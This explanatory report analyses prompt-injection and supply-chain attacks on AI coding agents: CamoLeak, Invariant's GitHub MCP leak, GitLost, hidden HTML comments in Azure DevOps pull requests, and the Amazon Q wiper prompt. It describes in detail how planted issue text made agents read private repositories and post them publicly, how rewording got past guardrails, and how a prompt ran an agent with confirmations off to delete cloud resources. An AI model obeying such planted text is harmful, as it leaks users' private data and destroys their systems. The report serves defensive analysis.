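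He used this method to extract the description of an unfixed security flaw from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for the name of a type of cloud password and send him what it found. This search went further than the attack on Duo, where the instruction had to specify which merge request to fetch.

GitHub's fix was broader than GitLab's. Legit Security says that GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August. SecurityWeek describes the change more narrowly, as a ban on using Camo to leak users' information. Removing images takes a feature away from users, but it leaves no list of trusted addresses in which a researcher could find a gap.

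GitHub had tried the narrower remedy before. In June 2024 a researcher demonstrated the ordinary image leak in the VS Code version of Copilot Chat. According to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub responded by blocking images from untrusted domains. CamoLeak got past a similar restriction because one trusted domain forwarded requests to an untrusted one, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. GitLab's list would fail in the same way if any address on it forwarded requests to an untrusted domain.

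Turning off images did not protect against the malicious package or a link that a user chooses to click. The person reading the answer still has to catch those.

### Were there real attacks?

The Duo and Copilot Chat cases are both demonstrations. The published accounts describe data that Legit Security took in its own tests and mention no other victims. For the later leak through Duo's reviews, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation as "none" a few days after the fix, according to GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-6945* (2025). OpenCVE lists the same value for the March 2025 flaw.

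The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, could easily give a different impression. OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025) classifies the case as an "AI incident" on the grounds that the attacks directly led to harm. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies CamoLeak the same way, though it mentions only proof-of-concept attacks. An AI system wrote both justifications, and anyone using the monitor's labels to count real attacks would wrongly include these two, which researchers carried out.

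## How did a public issue expose private repositories, and why did it happen again in 2026?

On 26 May 2025, four days after Legit Security published its attack on GitLab Duo, the security company Invariant Labs described a similar leak from GitHub. The Duo attack had to get its data out through the victim's browser, using an image on an outside server. Invariant attacked an agent that could write to GitHub on the user's behalf, so the agent could publish the private data there. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, 2025) documents the demonstration, and Willison summarised the post under the same title.

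### From a game's issue list to a salary

The agent ran in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application and used Claude 4 Opus. The researchers connected it to GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant read issues and files and open pull requests. The server uses the user's access token, which in this case covered the user's public and private repositories.

The researchers used their own accounts and data. They set up a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects and details about the user's life. They then filed an issue on the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done. According to Willison, who quotes it, the issue praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked for an addition based on the author's other repositories. Anyone who opened the issue could read this text, and might have taken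 it for an odd but friendly suggestion.

Acting as the user, the researchers then asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude followed the instructions in the planted issue. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the game's repository with information about the user, including their salary, a plan to move to South America, and the name of a private project, Jupiter Star. Anyone on the internet could read the pull request.

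All the tools in Invariant's attack worked as intended. The malicious text arrived as ordinary data through a tool the user had good reason to trust. This differs from "tool poisoning", an already known attack in which an attacker tampers with an MCP tool, for example by hiding instructions in its description. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call Invariant's kind of attack a "toxic agent flow", meaning a series of tool calls that a planted instruction turns into a leak.

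The user's request also made the injection harder to recognise. Issues are requests for work, and a user who asks an agent to look at them may well want it to act on some of them. An agent that ignored every instruction in an issue would be of little use for fixing bugs. To avoid this leak, Claude would have had to notice that a stranger was asking for private material.

### Confirmation and "always allow"

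By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the user had a chance to stop the attack before any data left, unlike the victims of EchoLeak and the Duo attack. The user had asked only to look at the open issues, which required reading one public repository. The attack also had to read private repositories and write to the public one. Each of these calls names the repository it reads or changes, so an attentive user could have noticed the extra ones.

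Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that many users have already given up this protection by choosing "Always Allow" and no longer monitor individual actions. They give no figures, and their demonstration tested the agent, not its users' habits. The claim is still plausible, because reading a long list of issues can take many calls, nearly all of them harmless, and a user who has approved twenty in a row has little reason to study the next one.

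"Always allow" is a standing permission that covers more than users may realise. A file-reading tool will read from any repository named in the call. Someone who permanently allows it while working on the game has therefore also allowed it for the private projects, unless the application limits the permission to one repository.

Even a user who confirmed every call could have missed the leak. Reading a private file and opening a public pull request are each harmless unless the file's contents end up in the pull request. To notice that, the user had to remember what the agent had read earlier and check the pull request's text for it before approving.

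The pull request offered no further protection because it was public as soon as it was created. The owner could reject it and keep the project's code unchanged, but strangers could already have read the salary. In the invented case of Ana and Ben, Ben could still have prevented the harm by refusing to merge.

### Was it GitHub's flaw?

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner first call their finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but later write that it is not a flaw in the server's code and that GitHub "alone cannot resolve this vulnerability through server-side patches". They consider it an architectural problem, to be solved in the system around the agent, and say it affects any agent using the server, whatever the model.

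As with GitLab's permission check in the Duo case, the agent's request came with valid access rights, and the server had no information about why the agent made it.

The user could be blamed for giving the agent such a broad token, since GitHub lets users restrict tokens to chosen repositories. If this token had covered only the game's repository, Claude would have found nothing private to read even if it had followed the planted instruction. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept that limited tokens give some protection but consider them too rigid, because they also restrict what the agent can do for its owner. Someone who wants help with ten projects would have to choose between one broad token and several narrow ones.

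That is inconvenient, but it does not refute the reply. A narrow token would certainly have stopped this attack, and no warning to the model could have guaranteed that. Invariant's stronger point is that connecting an assistant to an entire account is the easy choice, and users who make it see no sign of danger until a stranger files an issue.

A third possible cause is the model. Claude 4 Opus was new at the time, and Milanta and Beurer-Kellner chose it partly because they considered it highly aligned and secure. They argue that safety training can't anticipate the rules of every setting in which people use a model. Adding a biography to a project page is a normal task, and whether the salary in it may become public depends on facts about the owner. They also report that many commercially available injection detectors miss the attack, but they don't name the detectors or give a rate. A single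 successful run shows that the attack was possible with this model, but not how often it would work.

Invariant had a commercial interest in the answer, since its post recommends the company's own monitoring and access-control products. But the post includes an example, so readers can judge the main rule it proposes on its merits.

### One repository per session

The rule limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has made a call involving one repository, the software refuses calls to any repository with a different name or owner.

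In the Pac-Man case, this rule would have stopped the attack before any private text reached the model. Claude's first call went to the public repository, so the first attempt to read a private one would have failed. The rule would have worked however the stranger phrased the issue, and even if the user had chosen "always allow". In this respect it resembles GitLab's list of trusted addresses.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner play down a drawback of the rule. They say that it preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but a programmer who maintains a library and an application that depends on it often needs to change both together. Under the rule, the agent couldn't read the library while working on the application, so the programmer would have to transfer information between two sessions by hand or switch the rule off. People who find the rule tiresome may treat it as they treat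 confirmation prompts.

It also does not prevent every leak. The printed example covers actions on repositories, so it would not stop an agent that is also connected to a mailbox from copying an email into a public pull request. It would not help either when the public and private material belong to the same project. The comment that made GitLab Duo reveal the titles of confidential issues could still have worked if those issues were in the project under review.

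Willison's trifecta suggests a more general rule, that a session may have any two of the three dangerous abilities but never all three. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can post in public would then get no private data from any source. The one-repository rule approximates this for GitHub and is easier to enforce, because software can compare two repository names without judging what counts as private.

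### What GitHub's secret blocking would have caught

In August 2025, GitHub's remote MCP server, which users connect to over the internet, began scanning agents' tool calls to public repositories for credentials such as passwords and access tokens. By default, it blocks any call that contains one and explains why, but the user can follow a link to proceed anyway. GitHub presented the feature as a protection against prompt injection, in particular against public text that tricks an agent into pasting credentials into a tool call.

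This check would not have caught the leak in Invariant's demonstration, where the agent revealed the name of a project, a plan to move abroad and a salary. Scanners can look for credentials because many have a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a long random string, but a salary is just a number that only context makes private. GitHub warned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks" and does not cover channels it doesn't scan.

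The safeguard is still worth having because stolen credentials let an attacker take much more. In the attack on Copilot Chat, Mayraz looked specifically for cloud passwords. If one of the private repositories had contained a token in a known format and Claude had copied it into the pull request, the server could have stopped the call even if the user had chosen "always allow". The block also warns users better than an ordinary confirmation does, because it appears rarely and identifies the problem.

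But the feature addresses only one kind of private data, and the agent can still read everything the token allows. GitHub's notice also advises users to give their tokens the least access they need, so users were still responsible for deciding how much access to grant, the decision that mattered most in Invariant's case.

### GitLost, July 2026

In February 2026, GitHub began a preview of Agentic Workflows, which lets a team write instructions in plain English for an AI agent to carry out inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system. The agent starts whenever a chosen event occurs in the repository, such as when someone opens an issue, and "no human signs off first", according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). In Invariant's demonstration, a person had at least started the conversation and could watch it.

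On 6 July 2026, Levi, research lead at Noma Security, described in *GitLost* how the company had made such an agent publish a file from a private repository. The workflow ran when a person or another automatic process assigned an issue to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and reply with a comment.

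Noma wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's note after a customer meeting, with a short list of questions. One was about the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent answered them all in a public comment that included the private file. Noma used its own repositories for the test, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports. The leaked file contained little more than a statement that the repository was for testing.

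Levi writes that the attacker needed no coding skills, access or credentials. In practice, an attacker would need a GitHub account to file the issue and, as in the Duo attack, the private repository's name. Somebody or something also had to assign the issue. Levi attributes this to a GitHub automation, whereas MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which examined the public test files, says that the researchers assigned it themselves. If an employee normally assigns issues, that employee could notice the strange question, which was in plain view. Levi reports that the attack also works with other triggers, so a company whose agent answers every new issue would not have that check.

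The design included several automatic safeguards. According to MCP Directory, the agent had a read-only GitHub token, and a separate component held the credentials. The agent could only propose a comment, which a different job with its own permissions would publish. GitHub had also added a step that scans proposed output for threats. GitHub's guardrails refused the planted request at first, but Noma got past them by rewording it.

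The separate publishing job, like the split review agent that GitLab recommends, limits what an injected agent can do. Noma's agent, for example, could not have deleted a repository or changed any code. The separate job did not prevent the leak, because the harmful part was the text of the comment, which the job passed on. MCP Directory found that the settings allowed only a single comment but accepted any content in it. A read-only token does not help either, because it still lets the agent read the private data that the attack leaks.

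Accounts disagree about which model the agent used. Expert Insights says GitHub Copilot processed the issue, but the workflow file that MCP Directory reproduces names Claude Opus 4.6. If the file is right, a newer model than the one in Invariant's demonstration still followed a stranger's request. Either way, the agent's reading tools came from GitHub's MCP server, the same product as in that demonstration. Agentic Workflows run the server in a separate container. Invariant had said in 2025 that patching the server would not solve the problem.

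### Did the researchers cause their own leak?

Noma told GitHub about the finding before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a note in GitHub's documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but that GitHub had not added it and did not answer questions from the news site The Register. At the time of publication, MCP Directory had found no code fix and no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue.

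Several developers commenting on Noma's test issue thought there was nothing to fix, because the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answers the public. The permissions declared in the workflow file covered only its own repository, so the wider access must have come from a separate credential. GitHub's documentation advises teams to limit access to the repositories they need. In these developers' view, Noma had ignored that advice and then reported the result as a vulnerability.

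MCP Directory accepts the facts but not the conclusion. Researchers who want to demonstrate the effect of a risky setting have to choose that setting, so their choice proves nothing. The important question is how many organisations have made the same choice for convenience. MCP Directory guesses that the number is "more than zero", but none of the published accounts gives a count.

The developers are right that GitLost depends on a configuration that GitHub advises against, and headlines about GitHub's agent leaking private repositories wrongly suggest that every customer was exposed. But the guardrails and the threat scan are meant for workflows where something has gone wrong. In Noma's test they failed to stop an ordinary question, so a team could not have safely relied on them to make up for a broad token.

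Such a token is riskier than it used to be. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Vijendra Malhotra, a part-time technology chief for companies, argues that a private repository kept its contents safe only while every reader was an employee. An organisation might share a token among its internal tools for years without trouble, because those tools did only what their programmers had written. An agent with the same token also responds to what outsiders write. Malhotra advises treating everything the agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

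Noma recommends narrow permissions, limits on what agents may post in public, and separating users' text from the agent's instructions. That separation is difficult when the agent's job is to answer what users write. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that an agent's users mean their text as instructions, so the fix for SQL injection does not carry over.

The demonstration is not evidence of theft, and two months later *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed use of GitLost by attackers.

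### Hidden text in Azure DevOps pull requests

On 21 July 2026, two weeks after GitLost, Manifold Security disclosed a similar leak in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Microsoft's MCP server for the service lets a programmer's AI assistant read pull requests, internal wikis and build pipelines with the programmer's own permissions.

Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes the demonstration. The attacker, who had access to one project, opened a legitimate-looking pull request with instructions in an HTML comment in its description. The web page did not show the comment, but the server passed it on to the assistant. When a colleague asked the assistant to review the pull request, the assistant opened a pipeline in a second project, which the attacker could not access, retrieved confidential pages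 from that project's wiki, and posted them on the attacker's pull request.

This attacker was already an insider to some degree, such as a contractor or an employee on another team. The leak went to people who could see the first project, a smaller audience than in the GitHub cases, but it may matter just as much to a company that separates its projects to keep clients' work apart. In the system's records, the activity would have looked like a reviewer reading pages they were allowed to read.

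The reviewer was doing what a careful colleague should do and had asked the assistant for help. That request triggered the attack, because the hidden text had no effect until the assistant examined it. Underhill does not mention any request for confirmation before the assistant opened the second project or posted the result, and he recommends that companies require human approval for that kind of access. He also notes that the attack might need no human action where reviews start automatically.

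Microsoft had a defence against this kind of attack but had applied it unevenly. The technique, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server's tools used it for text from pipelines and wikis but not for pull request descriptions. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the company Secure.com, says that Microsoft "forgot one door". Pull request descriptions were arguably the most exposed of the three, because anyone who proposes a change writes one.

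Spotlighting could be extended to descriptions, though the researchers say it only makes attacks harder. Removing HTML comments before the assistant receives the description would do more against this attack, since the assistant would read the same text as the reviewer. It would not have helped against the issues that Invariant and Noma wrote, which were visible to everyone.

According to Underhill, Microsoft acknowledged the report, assessed the problem and gave it a priority. He gives no date for a fix. Aviatrix, a network security company, calls the disclosure an "incident", but the published accounts describe only a proof of concept.

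A few months earlier, Microsoft (2026) had announced labels showing which of the server's tools only read, which can make destructive changes and which reach outside systems. Applications can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. The labels would be of limited use here, because fetching another project's wiki page is a read-only action, and an application that allows all read-only actions without confirmation would allow the step that exposed the data. In the same update, Microsoft said it had recently given the remote server a tool for voting on pull requests. The demonstration did not involve voting, but an assistant that can vote and obeys hidden text in a description could, in principle, be made to approve the change it was asked to check.

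### Why the 2025 remedies did not prevent the 2026 leaks

All three demonstrations used an agent with the full trifecta that Willison describes. Vendors keep building this combination because it is useful. An agent that helps with issues has to read them and post its answers where the questioner will find them, and it gives better answers when it can access other repositories. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents in build pipelines, describes the same combination in those agents, with the added risk that they can often run commands.

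Each of the 2025 remedies covered only part of the problem. GitHub's secret blocking looked for credentials, and neither of the 2026 demonstrations leaked any. Invariant's one-repository rule would probably have stopped both, since each agent crossed from one repository or project into another. But the rule was an optional policy from an outside company, and the 2026 products did not enforce it by default. Advice to create narrow tokens helps users who follow it, but Microsoft's server did not depend on a separate token in the same way. It used the reviewer's own permissions, and a senior programmer may need access to many projects.

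Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen injection attempts, including instructions hidden in HTML comments, in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. These attempts targeted other people's systems, but they do not by themselves establish that any data got out.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by MCP Directory argues that an agent answering the public should be treated as another way for the public to use GitHub, so it should have no access that the person writing to it lacks. Under that rule, Noma's agent couldn't have read the private repository, because the issue's author couldn't. The rule would also have stopped the other two leaks if the agent's access had dropped to that of the issue or pull request author once it read their text. But the agent would lose the wider access that made it useful, and in a session where it read text by several people,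 it could use only what the least trusted of them may see.

MCP Directory's own advice is less strict. It recommends that a workflow outsiders can trigger have no access to private repositories unless a person approves the step in between, and that a person also approve public comments. The reviewer would need to see the text's source as well as its content. The private file in Noma's test was a short, dull description of a test repository, and it would have looked like a correct answer in a draft reply to a sales executive's questions.

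## How did a destructive prompt get into a public release of Amazon Q?

On 17 July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, released version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension to its customers. The extension adds an AI coding assistant to Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An intruder had added a prompt to this version that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and then their servers, storage and accounts in Amazon's cloud. This was a real attack, unlike the leaks from Slack AI, Copilot, GitLab Duo and GitHub, which were demonstrations.

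SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reported more than 964,000 total installs since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's online store. AWS didn't say in its bulletins how many people received version 1.84.0. VS Code updates extensions in the background, as the security company Koi pointed out, so users could have received that version without doing anything.

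### From a Sunday commit to a Thursday release

Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, reconstructed the attack from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. He published his account on his blog, mbgsec (2025), with times in UTC.

On the morning of Sunday 13 July, an account named lkmanka58 filed an issue on the extension's repository, calling Amazon Q deceptive and urging people to boycott it. At 19:26, a different account added a backup file to the repository, in which Bargury found nothing harmful. Fifteen minutes later, an automation account created a tag, which marks one particular version of a project's files.

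The attack took two commits, or saved changes. At 20:10, lkmanka58 put the destructive prompt and the code to launch it in the backup file. At 20:30, the same account changed the script that packages the extension for release so that it fetched the backup file from the tagged version and used it in place of one of the extension's real source files.

AWS released the compromised version, 1.84.0, four days later, at 20:29 on 17 July. It removed the change to the packaging script the next evening and published a clean version, 1.85.0, at 03:58 on 19 July, about 31 hours after releasing 1.84.0. The repair pull request had three reviewers, more than Bargury found on the requests before and after it.

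Some press accounts give dates that conflict with the log. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, says that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the clean version came out the next day, but that version was already four days old when the story broke on 23 July. Koi wrote that version 1.84 contained the prompt for "five whole days", but seems to have counted from the day of the commits, when no user could yet have received the instructions.

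Accounts also differ on how AWS found out. Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS in the newsletter Last Week in AWS, credited a reporter's questions. According to AWS's bulletin AWS-2025-015, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS found the malicious code while investigating a weakness that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported in one of its services. AWS does not say when it received that report, but its account fits the log better, since it had removed the code several days before any article appeared.

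### A pull request that nobody had to merge

On the day the story broke, Quinn wrote that a hacker had submitted a pull request and "It got merged." Koi also wrote that AWS had merged a malicious pull request, and asked who had reviewed it and whether anyone had raised concerns. Many readers will know the incident as a story about a careless reviewer.

The attacker's account is slightly different. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, the attacker claimed to have submitted a pull request and planted the malicious code afterwards. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* quotes more of the interview, in which the attacker said the request came at the end of June from an account with no existing access and yielded "admin credentials on a silver platter". The code went in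 on 13 July, so in this version the attacker used those credentials to insert it about two weeks after the request.

AWS explained how that could happen in a second bulletin, AWS-2025-016. The weakness was in CodeBuild, the AWS service that runs build pipelines for AWS and its customers. A project can have CodeBuild test every new pull request automatically (AWS, 2025). Testing a change usually means running it, so a stranger's code runs on the build machine. That machine's memory holds the access token CodeBuild uses to connect to the repository, and the stranger's code could copy it. AWS confirmed that an attacker had taken the tokens for two of its own repositories this way, one holding the Amazon Q extension and the other a library for Microsoft's .NET.

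Wiz's *AWS CodeBuild vulnerability allows build process secrets extraction* notes that attackers had already used a similar method against tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub automation that many projects share.

The stolen token could write to the repository as well as read it. AWS says the attacker used it to commit code directly, and that the code was "automatically included in a release". AWS assigned CVE-2025-8217 to the problem in the extension.

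If AWS is right, the attacker got in through a pull request that an automated build ran without anyone having to accept it. Vetting pull requests, as Quinn advised, would not have prevented this, because the build could have finished before a reviewer opened the page. Koi asked who approved the change, but it may be that nobody did.

### What the public record lacks

There is good evidence of what the attacker inserted and when. GitHub keeps commits even after someone deletes their branch or tag, so Bargury could still read both malicious commits. Outsiders mostly have to rely on AWS's account of how the attacker got in.

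Bargury searched GH Archive for anything lkmanka58 had done in the repository in June and found nothing. In a follow-up post on mbgsec, he reported no deleted pull requests from June either. This doesn't refute AWS's explanation, because the attacker mentioned a random account, which may not have been lkmanka58, and may have given the wrong date. The news site The Stack also describes how an attacker can withdraw the harmful part of a pull request once the build has run, so that the rest looks harmless.

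Someone has since deleted the tag and the angry issue, and then the attacker's account and its repositories. Bargury had looked at one of those repositories, created on 13 June, the day before it disappeared. Its code tried to use an AWS access role whose name referred to CodeWhisperer, Amazon's earlier coding assistant. This suggests that the attacker's interest in the product went back at least a month.

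The role of the other account, which added the backup file, is also unclear. Its owner had made genuine changes to the project, and the attacker's second commit copied the message and date of one of those changes. Bargury asks whether the owner was an innocent bystander whose work gave the attacker cover, and he found nothing that shows otherwise.

Through The Stack, he asked AWS to identify the pull requests used to steal the tokens, the permissions the tokens had, and the repositories where the weakness had existed and for how long. He also asked what else AWS had told GitHub to delete, and how AWS had found the theft, so that other projects could run the same search. AWS's two July bulletins don't answer most of these questions. They describe the token as "inappropriately scoped" but don't specify what it could access.

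### The checks between the intruder and the user

The project's settings let CodeBuild build a stranger's code automatically, without a person approving it first. AWS now strongly advises customers not to automatically build pull requests from people they don't trust.

If the stolen token had been read-only, it would have given the attacker very little, because anyone can read a public repository. AWS recommends removing write permission unless a project absolutely needs it.

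Once the attacker could write to the repository, the remaining obstacle was any rule protecting its main branch, the version of the code from which AWS makes releases. GitHub lets a project block changes to that branch unless they come through a reviewed pull request. Matt Moore, co-founder of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that robust branch protections, or a requirement for signed commits, might have made the attack impossible. AWS has not explained whether the repository lacked such a rule or the token could override it.

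Nobody noticed the commit in the four days before the release. It went in on a Sunday evening, described as a routine bug fix. It contained a packaging script that downloaded a file, but not the prompt, which was in a separate commit outside the main branch. Koi says the file came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code Koi reproduces downloads it from AWS's own repository, which would have looked less suspicious.

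Automated tests could not have caught the payload either. The script fetched the file only when AWS was packaging a version for the public, so the tests ran on a clean extension rather than the one AWS shipped. Inspecting the finished package could have exposed the difference. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions, interviewed by ReversingLabs, recommends that kind of analysis along with mandatory code review.

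The release was the last chance to stop the payload inside AWS, and it happened automatically. As far as the evidence shows, nobody had looked at the change, unlike in the invented case of Ana and Ben, where Ben had at least looked at what the pipeline published.

### The part the AI was meant to play

When a user opened VS Code, the injected code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line tool and give it the prompt. Amazon Q did not write the payload, and no AI system helped get it into the release, unlike in the unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline, which began with the title of a GitHub issue.

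The injected code was also supposed to start Amazon Q with confirmations off. The command told Amazon Q to trust all its tools and not to interact with the user, so nobody would have seen a request to approve the deletions. The code did not go through the chat window, so it would not have triggered the confirmation that VS Code's agent mode asks for before it runs a command. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* had cited that confirmation as a reason to doubt that the attack could have achieved much.

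Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, the company behind GitLost, discussed the case with ReversingLabs as an example of indirect prompt injection. The case doesn't quite fit that description, because the prompt would have reached the model as the user's own request, as in SearchLeak. Defences that mark off outside text would therefore not have marked it.

Other experts think the AI mattered little. Moore said it "was the bait", and that the real problem was badly managed credentials. The attacker's remarks support him. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports the attacker saying that the same access would have been enough to run deletion commands directly or to install software that steals data. An ordinary program would have been more reliable than a prompt, which a model may refuse or misunderstand. AWS, Wiz and Bargury do not report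 testing whether Amazon Q would have obeyed a working version of the prompt.

Koi, by contrast, argues that an AI agent makes such an attack worse. Ordinary malware does what its author programmed, whereas an agent can search the victim's machine, find the cloud accounts it can access and work out how to empty them. That helps an attacker who doesn't know what each victim owns. It affects how much damage a payload can do, but the checks that failed at AWS would have let either kind through.

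### Did the payload run?

AWS's description changed over three days. According to SC Media, its first notice, on the evening of 23 July, mentioned an attempt at "a potentially unapproved code modification". In a later version, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), AWS acknowledged a commit aimed at Amazon Q's command-line tool and said faulty formatting would have kept it from working. By 25 July AWS was saying that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension but that a syntax error had stopped it from executing.

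Wiz, a cloud security company, wrote in *CodeBreach* that the payload "did execute on end users' machines" but failed because of a typo. Toulas mentions similar reports. The entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, as given in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), explains how both can be true: the injected code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Amazon Q tool. So the attacker's code ran on users' machines, but the model never received the prompt. Amazon, which assigned the CVE number, titled the entry "Inert Malicious script", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), though "inert" describes the code's effect better than its behaviour.

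Koi wrote "It worked". In context, this means the prompt reached the public release, since Koi then said that only luck prevented mass destruction. Koi also asked whether the whole assistant was broken at the time, and Tom's Hardware reported that the extension wasn't functional. In its bulletins, AWS attributed the fault only to the injected code.

The attacker claims the fault was deliberate. According to SC Media, they told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a warning, to see whether Amazon would admit its bad security. The code would look the same if the fault were accidental. The Stack thinks an intentional error likely, and Bargury's view of the attacker's skill lends this some support. He noted that the intruder hid the prompt outside the main branch, studied the build scripts and imitated a harmless commit. Someone that careful might be expected to test a single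 command, but skilled people also make typing errors, and an attacker whose payload has failed loses nothing by calling it a warning. Quinn described the hacker as "hardly a credible source".

Quinn also doubted that AWS could know that no customer had lost anything. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the victim's machine, where AWS could not see it. He wrote before AWS mentioned the syntax error, which largely resolves his doubt. If the call to Amazon Q fails on every machine, AWS can establish that from the code without examining anyone's computer. Wiz also concluded that the payload had failed.

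This was therefore a real attack with no known harm, and the evidence that this prompt did no harm is stronger than usual. The evidence is weaker on what else the attacker may have done with the tokens. AWS told reporters that it had confirmed no impact on customers' resources and had fixed both repositories. Bargury worries that anyone with the same access could have put a backdoor into other AWS developer tools, and that the public would probably not know.

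The flaw received a medium severity score of 5.1 out of 10 under the current standard, far below EchoLeak's. The score covers only the code that AWS shipped, which could do nothing, and not the access used to insert it.

### What AWS told its customers

AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 without an announcement. It gave its first public notice almost five days after releasing the clean version, and about ten hours after 404 Media's article. Kevin McLaughlin of The Information reported that earlier notice would have let customers check their computers for signs of trouble, and that AWS spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record. A former AWS manager told him the silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

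The advice was also inconsistent. In a statement to reporters, Amazon presented the update to 1.85 as an added precaution, but its bulletin told customers to stop using every copy of 1.84.0, including modified versions, because they still contained the malicious code, even though it could not execute. A user who read only the statement to reporters had little reason to look for those copies.

### The CodeBuild repair and a second way in

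AWS replaced the stolen credentials and removed the malicious code. On 18 July it also changed its guidelines for handling contributions to the extension, Tom's Hardware reports. It added protections to CodeBuild against reading tokens from a build machine's memory, but warned that these were limited because code in a build can reach whatever the build environment can. For projects that still wanted automatic builds, AWS suggested, among other measures, a filter that accepts pull requests only from trusted users.

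The Amazon Q attack prompted Wiz to examine how well such filters worked. Wiz found seven AWS repositories with public CodeBuild pages, four of which were actively building pull requests. Those four already followed the advice, since each had a filter listing the GitHub ID numbers of approved maintainers.

The filters were missing two characters, so they checked whether a user's number contained an approved number instead of whether it equalled one. GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence, so new, longer numbers regularly contain old, shorter ones. Wiz obtained an account with a suitable number and submitted a pull request to AWS's software development kit for JavaScript. The request fixed a real bug but added a component that collected the token. CodeBuild accepted the account as a maintainer and ran the build.

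AWS's new memory protections did not prevent the theft because they did not cover one of the processes that held the token. The token belonged to an automation account with full control of the repository, and Wiz used it to make one of its own accounts an administrator. No AI system was involved in the theft or the takeover. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain this software kit, and the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also uses it. An attack like the one on Amazon Q could have reached far more people through the kit.

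Wiz stopped at that point and reported the problem on 25 August 2025, less than six weeks after the release of version 1.84.0. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours and added further memory protections in September. *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild*, AWS's bulletin 2026-002-AWS of 15 January 2026, attributes the problem to the settings of four projects and not to CodeBuild itself. AWS also checked its other open-source repositories and searched the logs, and found that nobody else had used the flaw.

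That distinction is fair for the filters, but in both cases CodeBuild kept a powerful token where untrusted code could reach it. Wiz considers the memory protections useful but imperfect, and prefers to prevent untrusted builds from starting. CodeBuild now has a setting that requires someone to approve a pull request's build in a comment before it runs.

This has a person make the first of the missing checks before any of the stranger's code runs. That person could still miss a bad request. A maintainer looking quickly at Wiz's request would have seen a useful bug fix with one new component. Wiz therefore also recommends giving each project its own token with the fewest permissions that will work, which limits the damage when a maintainer approves a bad request.

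### Commands that Amazon Q ran without asking

The July attacker had to turn confirmations off, but in some situations Amazon Q already ran commands without them. Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* that instructions planted in a file could make the VS Code extension run an attacker's commands without the developer's consent, through ordinary indirect prompt injection.

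AWS responded in bulletin AWS-2025-019 on 7 October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) explains that the assistant could run common commands for searching files or printing text without human confirmation, and that invisible characters could sometimes disguise what those commands did. AWS presumably hadn't required confirmation because such commands look harmless, but they can do more than their names suggest. It began requiring confirmation for them on 17 July, the day it released the compromised extension.

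A related flaw involved commands that look up an internet address. The lookup sends the address to outside servers, so it could leak data much as the images did in the attacks on Copilot and Duo. The developer had to accept the planted suggestion first, but was not asked separately to confirm the lookup. AWS added that confirmation request on 29 July.

The bulletin also covers Kiro, AWS's AI code editor. Until 1 August, an attacker who could already plant instructions on the user's system could get Kiro to run code without confirmation in either of its two modes. AWS added a confirmation step only to Supervised mode, so the fix changes nothing for people who use Autopilot mode, who have chosen to let the agent proceed by itself.

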